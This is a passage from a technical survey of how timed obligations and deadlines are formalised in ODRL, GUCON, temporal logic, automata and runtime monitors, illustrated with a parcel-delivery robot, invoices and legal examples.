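A violation of the last element in a chain has no remedy. A cascade can also end in a sanction that the violator has no opportunity to violate. For example, the bank itself blocks the account, and the couple keep their money.

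A third way to end a cascade is to forbid it. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is a web standard for rules about the use of data and digital content. W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* lets a duty have a "consequence" but does not let a consequence have another consequence. For example, a party that agrees to delete a document and fails to do so must pay 10 euro to a charity and must still delete the document.

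Duties with consequences in ODRL thus persist by default, even after a fixed deadline has passed. If someone had to provide data by that deadline, no later action can satisfy the duty as written. W3C therefore asks implementers to provide some way of making the original duty satisfiable again.

*Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (Salas, Pareti and colleagues, 2025) handles late performance with a second test that ignores the deadline. Under its definition, a missed deadline leaves no violation if the records contain both the late performance and the consequence, and the consequence is dated no earlier than the deadline. A customer who misses the deadline but pays the invoice on 5 April and the fine on 6 April is no longer in violation. Paying only one is not enough. The paper separates duties that have a consequence from plain obligations, because a plain obligation stays violated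 after a missed deadline whatever the party does later.

This definition cannot express the wedding cake obligation, since the baker would have to deliver a cake after the wedding to repair the violation. It also contains no current date, so in a log that is still running, the obligation to pay an invoice already counts as violated on 10 March, although three weeks remain. This is harmless in a finished log. W3C's *formal semantics*, a draft on how software should evaluate ODRL policies, does not yet settle the matter. Its only worked example of a free-standing obligation is to pay 500 euros with no deadline, and the obligation's state is "not-set" while the payment is missing.

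### Fulfilment before the trigger

Some duties, which Governatori calls *preemptive*, can be fulfilled before they come into force. If a preemptive duty to achieve α is in force from step n to step m, the agent violates it only if α is false at every step up to m, including the steps before n.

An Australian anti-money-laundering law requires certain movements of physical currency to be reported at any time before they take place, and Governatori classes this duty as preemptive. The duty to acknowledge a complaint is non-preemptive, because nobody can acknowledge a complaint before receiving it. The telecommunications code contains 41 preemptive and 49 non-preemptive achievement obligations.

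If the robot must notify the recipient before closing, a message sent at step 0, before the pickup, counts only if the duty is preemptive. But the preemptive condition doesn't limit how early the fulfilment can occur, so a message about last week's parcel would also satisfy the duty unless α specifies the parcel.

### Deadlines as data

GUCON is a framework for rules about the use of data. In its 2025 extension by Akaichi and colleagues, an obligation is a record with five fields: who must act, the action, the resource, the start time and the deadline. An event has the first three fields and an execution time. Given a time t, the software uses the events up to t to assign each obligation one or more states: active, not satisfied, fulfilled, violated or expired.

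In their hospital example, a patient leaves at 10:30 on 20 July 2025, so the doctor has until 22:30 to sign the diagnostic report. The doctor signs at 12:30. At 10:00 the next morning, the obligation is both fulfilled and expired.

Suppose instead that the doctor signs at 23:30. At 23:00 the obligation is expired and violated. After the signature, the paper's formal definition and its algorithm give different results. Under the definition, an obligation is violated only if the records contain no execution of the action, so the violation disappears at 23:30. The obligation is still not fulfilled, because the signature falls outside the permitted period. The algorithm also counts an execution after the deadline as a violation, so the violation remains. None of the ten test cases includes a late signature, so the tests do not reveal the difference.

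The overall verdict also changes, because in GUCON a set of records is compliant when no expired obligation is violated. Under the definition, the late signature makes the hospital compliant again. The algorithm is better for an auditor, who needs to know that the report was late.

Similarly, if the doctor signs at 10:00, before the discharge, the obligation can never become fulfilled, but it never becomes violated either, because an execution is on record. The framework can still express a preemptive duty, because the start time may be left undefined. For example, the patient's duty to sign a discharge form before the scheduled end of the stay has no start time, so any signature before then counts.

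The record has no field for persistence or for a sanction. GUCON defines an expired obligation as no longer enforceable, which fits the wedding cake but hardly fits a diagnostic report that the hospital still needs. Requiring the doctor to still sign after the deadline and also explain the delay would take an additional rule for each duty, with its own start time and deadline.

The table shows, for each of the nine types, the minimum that a record must store after the deadline. If an achievement obligation is preemptive, the record must also include any fulfilment from before the trigger.

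| Type | Example | What the record must store after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement obligation, persistent, with sanction | Invoice with a fine | Date of the violation; whether the original duty is still open; the fine, its deadline and its payment |
| Achievement obligation, persistent, no sanction | Invoice without a fine | Date of the violation; whether the original duty is still open |
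| Achievement obligation, non-persistent, with sanction | Wedding cake | Date of the violation; the cancelled duty to pay |
| Achievement obligation, non-persistent, no sanction | Dinner guests | Whether the agent met the deadline |
| Maintenance obligation, with sanction | Bank balance, blocked account | Date of each violation; the sanction and whether it still applies |
| Maintenance obligation, no sanction | The robot's cold parcel | Date of each violation |
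| Achievement permission | Returning a product | The date on which the permission ended |
| Maintenance permission, with sanction | Overdraft with interest | The date on which the permission ended; each later day in violation; interest owed |
| Maintenance permission, no sanction | Overdraft without interest | The date on which the permission ended; each later day in violation |

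## How are timed obligations written in temporal logic and turned into automata?

A program that supervises the robot on its way must track a duty at every step, whereas an auditor can judge the duty afterwards from a record of dates. The program usually does this with an automaton built from a temporal formula. Neufeld and colleagues gave formulas for punctual, maintenance and achievement obligations in 2024 and were still using them in 2026. The table also includes the eventual obligation.

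| Obligation | Compliance specification | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | □(β → α) | ♢(β ∧ ¬α) |
| Maintenance | □(β → δ R α) | ♢(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
| Achievement | □(β → α R ¬δ) | ♢(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |
| Eventual | □(β → ♢α) | ♢(β ∧ □¬α) |

A compliance specification is true of exactly the traces that respect the norm, and a violation specification is true of exactly the traces that breach it. The violation specification for the delivery duty is true when the robot picks up a parcel at some step and, from that step on, no delivery occurs before the office closes. The one for the cold duty is true when, after some pickup, the parcel is warm at a step with no delivery before it.

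Each violation specification is the negation of its neighbour in the table. For the achievement obligation the derivation takes four steps:

1. ¬□(β → α R ¬δ) is the negation of the compliance specification.
2. ♢¬(β → α R ¬δ) is equivalent, because a condition that does not always hold must fail at some step.
3. ♢(β ∧ ¬(α R ¬δ)) follows because an implication fails only when its first part is true and its second part false.
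4. ♢(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) follows from the definition of release, under which φ R ψ is short for ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ).

The same four steps turn δ R α into ¬δ U ¬α.

### Building the two automata

The transitions come from a property of "until". Whether ¬α U δ is true at a step depends only on the facts at that step and on whether the same formula is true at the next one:

¬α U δ = δ ∨ (¬α ∧ ◯(¬α U δ))

Suppose the robot has picked up a parcel. If the office closes now, the formula is true and the robot is in violation. If the robot delivers now and the office does not close, the formula is false and the duty is over. In every other case, the same formula is evaluated again at the next step, so the automaton can stay in the same state. One state, *pending*, therefore covers the whole period between pickup and closing, however long it lasts. The automaton also needs an *idle* state for when there is no open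 duty and a final state, *violated*.

| State | Facts at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| idle | no β | idle |
| idle | β and δ | violated |
| idle | β and α, no δ | idle |
| idle | β, neither α nor δ | pending |
| pending | δ | violated |
| pending | α, no δ | idle |
| pending | neither α nor δ | pending |
| violated | anything | violated |

The maintenance automaton comes from the corresponding equation for ¬δ U ¬α. It is the automaton for the cold duty introduced at the beginning, with its states renamed *active* and *violated*.

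| State | Facts at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| idle | no β | idle |
| idle | β, no α | violated |
| idle | β, α and δ | idle |
| idle | β and α, no δ | active |
| active | no α | violated |
| active | α and δ | idle |
| active | α, no δ | active |
| violated | anything | violated |

Delivery is the content α of the achievement obligation and the deadline δ of the maintenance obligation. The next table shows both automata run on the robot's original trace and on a worse one, in which the parcel is warm at step 3 and arrives after closing.

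| Step | Original trace | Delivery duty | Cold duty | Worse trace | Delivery duty | Cold duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | idle | idle | none | idle | idle |
| 1 | pickup, cold | pending | active | pickup, cold | pending | active |
| 2 | cold | pending | active | cold | pending | active |
| 3 | cold | pending | active | warm | pending | violated |
| 4 | cold | pending | active | cold | pending | violated |
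| 5 | cold, delivery | idle | idle | cold | pending | violated |
| 6 | closing | idle | idle | cold, closing | violated | violated |
| 7 | trolley back | idle | idle | cold, delivery | violated | violated |

In both machines, no input leads out of the violated state. Counting a second late parcel therefore requires adding a reset, which is not part of the formula.

The trolley duty produces an automaton with a different shape. On finite traces, ♢(β ∧ □¬α) is true whenever the trace ends with the trolley still out. The formula's automaton has only two states, idle and pending. Pending is the final (accepting) state, and the robot leaves it by bringing the trolley back.

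The size of the automaton for an LTLf formula may be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, a paper on learning with several objectives at once, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan observe that size depends most on the number of temporal operators and how deeply they are nested, and that the automata for most norms stay manageable. Combining several norms makes the learning problem larger, because the agent has to keep track of every automaton's state along with its own. The robot's three duties have 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations of states, so a building with 500 positions gives up to 9,000 states to learn over. Some combinations never occur. For example, before any violation, the delivery duty cannot be idle while the cold duty is active, because both run from pickup to delivery.

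### Several pickups, and facts that last

If a robot picks up a second parcel while the first is still on the trolley, it triggers the same norm twice, but the automaton needs only one pending state. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* proves this for event deadlines, where both periods end at the same closing event. For an achievement obligation, checking the later period is enough, because a delivery within it also falls within the earlier one. For a maintenance obligation, checking the earlier period is enough, because it contains the later one.

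The formulas represent "delivery" as a fact that is true or false at a step, with no reference to a particular parcel. So if two parcels are due, delivering one discharges both duties. To keep the duties apart, the designer needs a separate fact and a separate automaton for each parcel.

A similar error can occur when the robot delivers one parcel at the front desk and collects another there at the same step. Pickup and delivery are then both true, so the automaton goes to idle, and delivering the old parcel discharges the duty for the new one. Writing □(β → ◯(α R ¬δ)) prevents this, because the robot can then fulfil the duty only from the step after the trigger.

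The designer must also decide whether each fact describes an event or a lasting condition. If δ is "the office closes", it is true for one step each day, and a robot that picks up a parcel at midnight has until the next evening to deliver it. If δ is "the office is closed", it is true all night, and the automaton goes straight from idle to violated when the robot picks up the parcel. A numerical deadline can be missed if it is written as an exact value. In the Pac-Man experiments, the duty to eat a ghost ends when the score reaches 100, but food adds 10 points and every step subtracts 1, so the score can jump from 95 to 104. The deadline therefore has to be written as "100 or more".

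Triggers raise the same issue in business processes, where a fact that one task makes true stays true until a later task reverses it. *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest, 2020) starts an obligation only at a step whose task makes the trigger true. Otherwise a single order would start the obligation again at every step until a later task reversed it.

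### On time at closing, and offices that never close

"Deliver before closing" does not specify whether a delivery at the same step as closing is on time. An *inclusive* reading accepts it, and an *exclusive* reading treats it as late. This choice is independent of the choice between weak and strong deadlines, which differ when the office never closes. Together, the two choices give four formulas, written here for the part that follows the trigger.

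| Reading | Compliance | Violation | Delivery exactly at closing | No closing, no delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive, weak | α R ¬δ | ¬α U δ | violation | no violation |
| Inclusive, weak | α R (α ∨ ¬δ) | ¬α U (¬α ∧ δ) | no violation | no violation |
| Exclusive, strong | ¬δ U (α ∧ ¬δ) | (¬α U δ) ∨ □¬α | violation | violation |
| Inclusive, strong | ¬δ U α | δ R ¬α | no violation | violation |

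The 2024 formula of Neufeld and colleagues is exclusive and weak, because ¬α U δ rules out a delivery only at the steps before closing. The first operator of Dignum, Broersen and colleagues contains the same "until" and belongs in the same row. The achievement repeater is inclusive and weak. The operator of Mellema and Dignum applies only if the deadline will be reached, so it gives the same verdict as a weak reading when the office never closes.

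The 2020 definition by Colombo Tosatto and colleagues requires that, for every trigger, α hold at the same step or a later one, and that δ not hold at any step from the trigger up to, but not including, that one. This is ¬δ U α written out in full, so their reading is inclusive and strong. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* has nearly the same definition but omits the words that limit δ to the time after the trigger. Taken literally, it would make Tuesday's parcel impossible to deliver in time because of Monday's closing. The restriction is surely intended in both papers.

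Two changes convert any of the four readings into any other. Replacing δ by δ ∧ ¬α makes an exclusive formula inclusive, because a closing then counts only if there is no delivery at the same step. Replacing α by α ∧ ¬δ makes an inclusive formula exclusive. Adding "∧ ♢α" to a weak compliance formula makes it strong, because the robot must then deliver at some time in any case. The corresponding change to the violation formula is to add "∨ □¬α". Since ♢α and □¬α are the compliance and violation formulas for an eventual obligation, a strong deadline is a weak one plus a duty to deliver some day.

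In the automaton, changing from exclusive to inclusive affects only the steps where both α and δ hold. The automaton then moves from pending to idle if the robot delivers at closing, and stays idle if pickup, delivery and closing all happen in the same step. Changing from weak to strong makes pending a final state as well, since a finite trace that ends there contains no delivery.

The finite-trace papers avoid the last difficulty by assuming that the final step of every trace counts as a deadline, whatever facts hold there. No obligation can then be left open at the end. The weak and strong inclusive readings also give the same verdict, because an office that has not closed by the last step is treated as closing there. The assumption is natural for a business process, which ends with a definite last task. But if a robot's training run stops after 200 steps to limit computing time, the assumption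 makes that cut-off a deadline that nobody set.

Maintenance obligations have fewer variants in use. The formula δ R α requires the parcel to still be cold at the step of delivery, and both finite-trace papers require this as well. Unlike Neufeld and colleagues, they also require δ to occur, as "until" does and "release" does not, but the assumption about the last step removes this difference too. If the duty to keep the parcel cold should end just before the delivery step, the violation formula becomes ¬δ U (¬α ∧ ¬δ).

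### Counting steps

To require a delivery within k steps of pickup, one can list the permitted steps with the "next" operator. For k = 2 the compliance specification is

□(β → (α ∨ ◯α ∨ ◯◯α))

and the violation specification is

♢(β ∧ ¬α ∧ ◯¬α ∧ ◯◯¬α)

On a finite trace, the second formula needs the strong "next", so that a run that ends too early does not count as late. The first formula therefore needs the weak "next".

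The automaton replaces the single pending state with a countdown. A pickup without an immediate delivery leads to the state "k steps left". Each further step without a delivery lowers the number by one, and the automaton enters the violated state when the number reaches zero. A delivery returns it to idle. There are k counting states, so the automaton has k + 2 states. With k = 0 it has two, as it should, because a duty to deliver within zero steps is a punctual obligation.

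One counter is enough even if a second pickup occurs during the countdown, as long as one delivery discharges both duties. The older parcel is due first, so the counter continues without resetting. Keeping a parcel cold *for* k steps after every pickup also takes k + 2 states, but each new pickup must reset the counter to k because the newest duty lasts longest.

The automaton needs many more states when it must track each trigger separately. Suppose the robot must send a status report exactly k steps after every pickup. A report at one step does not fulfil the obligation to report at the next, so the automaton must record which of the last k steps had a pickup. This takes 2^k states plus one for violation, or 1,025 states for k = 10.

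The number of states also depends on the size of the time step. Milan's drivers have 24 hours to pay after entering the traffic zone. For one car, counting in minutes takes 1,442 states, and counting in seconds takes 86,402. If each car needs its own payment, the state counts multiply, so two cars counted in minutes give about two million combinations. A program could instead store two numbers, one for each car, and compare them with a clock. The full table of states is needed only if a method, such as tabular reinforcement learning, treats every combination as a separate case.

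LTLf cannot express some simple kinds of counting. An automaton with a few states can check that the robot logs the temperature at every second step, since it only has to track whether the current step is odd or even. No LTLf formula about logging alone describes exactly these traces. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi found that LTLf is less expressive than it may appear and proposed LDLf, a logic that adds the missing expressive power with essentially no extra computation.

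### Deadlines on a clock

*A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines* (Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, 2013) uses clock time directly and represents a norm as a triple (c, φ, ttf). If the condition c holds now, the agent must achieve φ within the time to fulfil, ttf. For example, (payment, receipt, 1) obliges a seller to send a receipt within one day of being paid.

A run is a sequence of states, each with a time attached. From one state to the next, either the facts change or the clock advances, never both, so actions take no time. When the trigger holds and φ does not, the norm creates an obligation with a fixed deadline d, equal to the current time plus ttf. The obligation disappears from any state in which φ holds. If the obligation is in force in one state and the clock in the next state is past d, a violation begins in that next state and persists.

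Suppose the robot picks up a parcel at 2:00 and has 30 minutes to deliver it. A delivery at exactly 2:30 is in time because the formal definition of a violation requires a time later than the deadline d, although the paper informally describes φ as due "before" the deadline. If the run has states at 2:25 and 2:40 and none in between, a violation appears only at 2:40. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk suggest limiting the gap between states to the interval at which the organisation checks for violations.

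They also require that the clock eventually pass every given time. The difference between weak and strong deadlines then disappears, since a clock deadline always arrives. They prove that an obligation the agent never fulfils eventually leads to a violation, provided no other norm cancels it.

The proviso matters because a repeated trigger may or may not move the deadline. When a fire alarm rings, everyone must leave the building within ten minutes, and the deadline does not move if the alarm keeps ringing. If someone announces over a loudspeaker that everyone must leave within ten minutes and repeats the announcement two minutes later, the deadline arguably does move. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk therefore add two relations between norms. A norm may *block* later applications of itself or of another norm, as with the alarm, or *cancel* earlier ones, as with the loudspeaker.

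An announcement every nine minutes would postpone the deadline forever. The requirement that every chain of postponements be finite rules this out, but it sets no maximum, so it still permits a thousand announcements.

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk point out that their norms resemble metric temporal logic formulas of the form □(p → ♢≤b q), which require q within b time units of every p, but they leave the exact relation for later work. This formula behaves like the alarm, because the deadline of the first ringing stays in force whatever happens afterwards. The loudspeaker needs a different formula, which is violated only if b time units pass with neither q nor a new announcement. In a step-counting automaton, the only change is that every announcement resets the counter to k.

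The framework has the same gap as the automata in its treatment of identical duties. In one of the paper's examples, an agent owes a 50-euro fine and receives a second fine for the same amount before the first is due. The framework stores two deadlines for the same condition φ, but a state in which φ holds removes every obligation to achieve φ, whatever its deadline. A single payment therefore settles both fines unless φ specifies which fine the agent has paid.

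### Governatori's objection

In these encodings, nothing in the formula marks α as obligatory. "Always, if pickup, then delivery before closing" could equally be a prediction about a very reliable robot. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori argues that LTL might for this reason be unsuitable for real norms, and tests it on a fictional privacy act modelled on Australian law:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
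- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

An organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. The destruction excuses the collection of personal information but does not mean the organisation had permission for it, so collecting the medical information remains illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, who all agreed.

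Let A stand for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for a court order and D for collecting medical information. The obvious translation of a prohibition on A is □¬A. But then the condition "A is forbidden and A happens" becomes □¬A ∧ A, which is a contradiction, so a rule about what follows a violation could never apply. Governatori therefore introduces a special operator for compensation, ⊗, where ¬A ⊗ B is true if A never happens or if B makes up for it at the same time or later. For permission he uses "eventually", because logicians commonly define a permission as the absence of a prohibition, and the negation of □¬A is ♢A. The act becomes:

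1. ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
2. C → ♢A
3. □¬A → □¬D
4. ♢A → ♢D

The organisation's run is illegal, but the formulas classify it as compliant because it satisfies all four. The first holds because B follows A, and the second because there is no court order. The third is meant to forbid D whenever A is forbidden, but A has happened, so □¬A is false and the formula requires nothing. The fourth holds because D has also happened.

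Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. "A will eventually happen" does not mean that A is permitted. They give up on translating "forbidden" and "permitted" and describe the runs themselves:

| Runs | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | □(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D)) |
| Compliant after compensation | ♢(¬C ∧ A) ∧ □((¬C ∧ A) → ♢B) ∧ □(¬C → ¬D) |
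| Violating | ♢(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬♢B))) |

Every run satisfies exactly one of these formulas. The organisation's run satisfies the third, because at its first step there is no court order and D is true.

The compensation in these formulas has no deadline, though Alechina and colleagues note that real rules would set one. They also note that "not read until destroyed" would express the defence better than B alone. Written as ¬read U destroyed, this is the inclusive strong reading again, with destruction as the content and reading as the deadline.

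Governatori had anticipated this kind of reply. He concedes that his example refutes only one formalisation, and that someone could sort the possible runs into legal and illegal ones and write formulas to match. He objects that people would then have done all the legal reasoning beforehand. In *No Time for Compliance*, Governatori and Hashmi (2015) made the same criticism of software that checks business processes with temporal logic.

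Both sides have a point, but about different tasks. The formulas of Alechina and colleagues classify every run correctly, which is all that monitoring requires. They do so because someone worked out that, under this act, permission to collect personal information is equivalent to having a court order, and wrote C wherever the permission mattered. If parliament later accepts the person's consent as well, a deontic logic needs one new rule, whereas here someone has to find and change C in all three formulas. This is a serious disadvantage for a large legal code that changes every year, but it hardly matters for a robot with three fixed duties.

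Neufeld and colleagues accept Governatori's conclusion that no LTL formula expresses an obligation, and say that their formulas represent norms only *implicitly*. Following Anderson, they define a duty through its violation. It helps that each norm has its own formula. In their merchant game, the agent must stay out of dangerous areas, and if bandits attack it in one, it must give up its goods. Joining the two compliance specifications with "and" makes the second superfluous, since an agent that never enters a dangerous area is never attacked in one. Once the agent enters a dangerous area, the combined formula is false whatever it does next. The separate violation specifications, ♢danger and ♢(danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload), still distinguish an agent that gives up its goods from one that does not.

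Separate formulas can also represent duties that conflict. Neufeld and colleagues forbade their Pac-Man agent to eat ghosts but also required it to eat one before scoring 100 points. No run that reaches 100 points can comply with both norms, but the two automata show which of the norms the agent broke.

The formula does not show whether an obligation is an achievement or a maintenance obligation. For example, a maintenance obligation to keep the office open until delivery has "not closing" as its content and delivery as its deadline, so its compliance specification is □(pickup → delivery R ¬closing). The achievement obligation to deliver before closing has exactly the same specification. A robot could have the duty to deliver and a doorkeeper the duty to keep the office open, and the same traces would violate both. A designer who needs the distinction has to record it outside the formula.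 Neufeld and colleagues do this in their 2025 definition, which lists maintenance obligations separately because their automata reset differently after a violation.

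## When can a violation be detected?

An observer can always detect a breach of the cold duty from some prefix of the trace, but can never detect a breach of the trolley duty this way. Computer scientists who verify programs call the first kind of requirement a *safety* property and the second a *liveness* property.

### Bad prefixes

A *property* is a set of infinite traces, such as the traces that satisfy a given LTL formula. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call a finite trace a *bad prefix* for a property if every infinite continuation is outside the property, and a *good prefix* if every infinite continuation is in it. A bad prefix is *minimal* if no shorter prefix of it is bad.

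Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally defined safety and liveness in *Defining Liveness*. Let P be a property, u a finite trace, σ and τ infinite traces, and σ_i the first i steps of σ.

Safety: if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σ_iτ ∉ P for every τ.

Liveness: for every u there is a τ such that uτ ∈ P.

Every violation of a safety property has a bad prefix, whereas a liveness property has no bad prefixes. The only property in both classes is the set of all traces, which no trace can violate. Many properties are in neither class, but each of these is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

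Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula expresses a safety property is PSPACE-complete, but for each obligation in this article, a few lines of argument are enough.

A trace violates the maintenance norm □(β → δ R α) when the trigger β holds at some step i and α fails at some step k ≥ i, with no δ from i to k − 1. No continuation of the prefix up to k can undo this, so that prefix is bad. If k is the first such step, the prefix up to k − 1 is not bad, because α may hold at every step from then on. Maintenance is therefore a safety property, and a violation can be detected at the first such failure of α. A punctual obligation is simpler because the trigger and the missing α fall on the same step.

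The argument for an achievement obligation with a weak deadline, □(β → α R ¬δ), is nearly the same. A violation consists of a trigger at i and a deadline at k, with no α from i to k − 1. The prefix ending at the first such k is bad, but the prefix ending at k − 1 is not, because the office may never close after it. The formula is therefore also a safety property, and a violation can be detected when δ occurs.

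Any finite trace can be extended to comply with the eventual obligation □(β → ♢α) by adding a step at which the robot returns the trolley, followed by steps with no further pickup. The norm is therefore a liveness property and has no bad prefixes. A robot that leaves the trolley out forever violates it, but no finite part of the trace proves this. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) makes the same observation about "eventually reach the goal" and contrasts such formulas with *finitary* ones, which can always be decided within a fixed number of steps. "Deliver within k steps of this pickup" is finitary. The distinction also affects what an agent can learn.

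A strong deadline combines a safety property and a liveness property. If the robot picks up a parcel and the office closes before any delivery, the prefix up to closing is bad, so the norm is not a liveness property. If the office never closes and the robot never delivers, the norm is violated without a bad prefix, so it is not a safety property either. Its safety part is the weak deadline, and its liveness part is the obligation to deliver eventually, which the strong reading adds. Alpern and Schneider split "until" in the same way, into a safety part about the order of events and a liveness part that requires the final event to happen.

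### Obligations in access control

Méry and Merz, in *Event Systems and Access Control*, apply this division to rules about who may do what in an information system. They treat permissions and prohibitions as safety properties, and obligations as liveness properties. They consider reading an obligation as a ban on doing anything else first, but reject this because a user who must change a password has to log in first.

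In Méry and Merz's main example, a bank's client must pay instalments for as long as money is due on a loan. Under their strict reading, an instalment must eventually follow. Under their weak reading (unrelated to weak deadlines), the debt may instead end in some other way, such as through one large extra payment. Neither reading has a bad prefix. Méry and Merz can still establish such obligations because they have a complete model of the system and use it to prove that every run fulfils them. The proofs rest on fairness assumptions, which exclude runs where an event remains due forever and never occurs. Someone who watches a single run of an unknown system has no such proof. Méry and Merz acknowledge that a real-time deadline, such as the end of the month, may be more natural, but they don't model one.

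### Violated, satisfied or undecided

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, build monitors that output false after a bad prefix, true after a good one, and inconclusive otherwise. They translate both the formula and its negation into Büchi automata and find the states from which each automaton can still accept some infinite continuation. The verdict is false if the trace so far leads to no such state in the formula's automaton, and true if it leads to none in the negation's automaton. The monitor reaches either verdict as early as the trace alone allows, at the end of a minimal bad or good prefix.

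The table gives the verdicts on the three duties that begin with the pickup at step 1, for the original run and for the run with a warm parcel and a late delivery.

| Step | Original run | Delivery | Cold | Trolley | Worse run | Delivery | Cold | Trolley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pickup, cold | undecided | undecided | undecided | pickup, cold | undecided | undecided | undecided |
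| 2 | cold | undecided | undecided | undecided | cold | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 3 | cold | undecided | undecided | undecided | warm | undecided | violated | undecided |
| 4 | cold | undecided | undecided | undecided | cold | undecided | violated | undecided |
| 5 | cold, delivery | satisfied | satisfied | undecided | cold | undecided | violated | undecided |
| 6 | closing | satisfied | satisfied | undecided | cold, closing | violated | violated | undecided |
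| 7 | trolley back | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | cold, delivery | violated | violated | undecided |

The table gives verdicts on the duties from one pickup. The norms apply *whenever* the robot picks up a parcel, and no finite trace can establish that the robot will always comply. For the norms, every "satisfied" in the table therefore becomes "undecided", while every "violated" stays the same.

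This leaves "undecided" as the only possible verdict on the trolley norm. While the trolley is out, the robot could still return it, and once it is back, the robot could take it out again and keep it. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) gives the same argument for the rule that a grant must eventually follow every request, and *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) calls it futile to monitor such a rule. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix *ugly* if no finite continuation of it is either good or bad. For the trolley norm, even the empty prefix is ugly, so there is no reason to start monitoring.

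"Monitorable" has more than one definition. For Bauer and colleagues, a formula is monitorable if it has no ugly prefix, meaning one after which no continuation can produce a verdict. Amara and colleagues require a monitor that detects every violation or one that detects every case of compliance. The delivery norm with a strong deadline meets only the first definition. After any prefix, another pickup followed by closing without a delivery would produce a verdict, so no prefix is ugly. But no monitor can detect the violation by a robot that waits forever in an office that never closes. The stricter definition is more useful for charging penalties, because when a norm meets it on the violation side, a monitor can detect every breach.

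Amara and colleagues also prove a test that depends only on how the formula is written. It applies to norms written with "until" and negation, where ♢φ counts as "true until φ". If every "until" without a time constraint lies under an odd number of negations, some monitor detects every violation. In each row below, the outer ♢ lies under one negation, so the result depends on the inner operator.

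| Norm | Formula | Inner operator | Passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cold until delivery | ¬♢(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | one negation | yes |
| Deliver before closing, weak | ¬♢(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | one negation | yes |
| Deliver before closing, strong | ¬♢(β ∧ ¬(¬δ U α)) | two negations | no |
| Deliver within 5 time units | ¬♢(β ∧ ¬♢≤5 α) | has a time limit | yes |
| Return the trolley some time | ¬♢(β ∧ ¬♢α) | two negations | no |

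The verdict "undecided" applies both when the trolley is in the corridor and when it is back in its place. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart therefore replace it with "possibly true" and "possibly false" in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, depending on whether the formula would be true or false if the trace ended now. The trolley norm is possibly false while the trolley is out and possibly true once it is back. An undelivered parcel gives "possibly true" under the weak reading of the deadline, because a trace that ends before closing contains no violation. A supervisor who wants a warning about parcels still on the trolley needs the strong reading.

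Some monitors report violations later than they could because they only unpack the formula step by step. Suppose a rule requires that at every step either the parcel is cold or, at the next step, the lid is both open and not open. The trace up to the first warm step is already a bad prefix, because the lid cannot be both open and not open, but a step-by-step monitor detects the violation only one step later. Kupferman and Vardi call a bad prefix *informative* if it contains the full explanation of the violation, and they expect formulas with uninformative bad prefixes to be rare in practice. Two norms that conflict after a violation could produce such a formula, for example if one requires the robot to open the lid of a warm parcel and the other forbids it.

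### When the deadline is on a clock

When a norm has a clock deadline, a monitor can reach a verdict from the passage of time alone, without a new event. Grosen and colleagues consider a rule that requires event *a* within 10 time units and forbids event *b* for the first 20. If *a* occurs at time 3 and an irrelevant event occurs at time 7, the verdict at time 7 is inconclusive. If no further event occurs, the verdict becomes "satisfied" once the clock is past 20. A monitor that checks the rule only when an event arrives would miss this change.

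Grosen and colleagues also add to the inconclusive verdict the minimum time before a definite verdict is possible. For example, if the robot must report to the depot between 30 and 40 minutes after pickup, consulting the monitor during the first 30 minutes is pointless. They prove that these times are computable for rules described by deterministic timed automata, but not for nondeterministic timed automata in general.

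The length of the period may also differ from one trigger to the next. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a verifier that must decide on each request by a deadline that depends on the request's data. Metric first-order temporal logic allows only constant bounds, so the software computes the deadline when the request is made and stores it in the request's record. The monitor then compares the time of the decision with the stored deadline. If no decision is made, the monitor has no decision time to compare, so it must also check the current time against the deadline.

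### Too late, known to be too late, recorded as late

The monitors described so far report a late delivery only at closing time, although on-time delivery may have become impossible much earlier. Suppose the robot picks up a parcel four steps from the address, with seven time steps left until closing. It sets off in the wrong direction and turns round after two steps. An observer knows the floor plan and the closing time but receives the robot's position only at every fourth step.

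| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to the address | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Steps to closing | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | closed |
| Delivery in time still possible | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Observer's verdict | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |
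| Formula's verdict | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | violated | violated |

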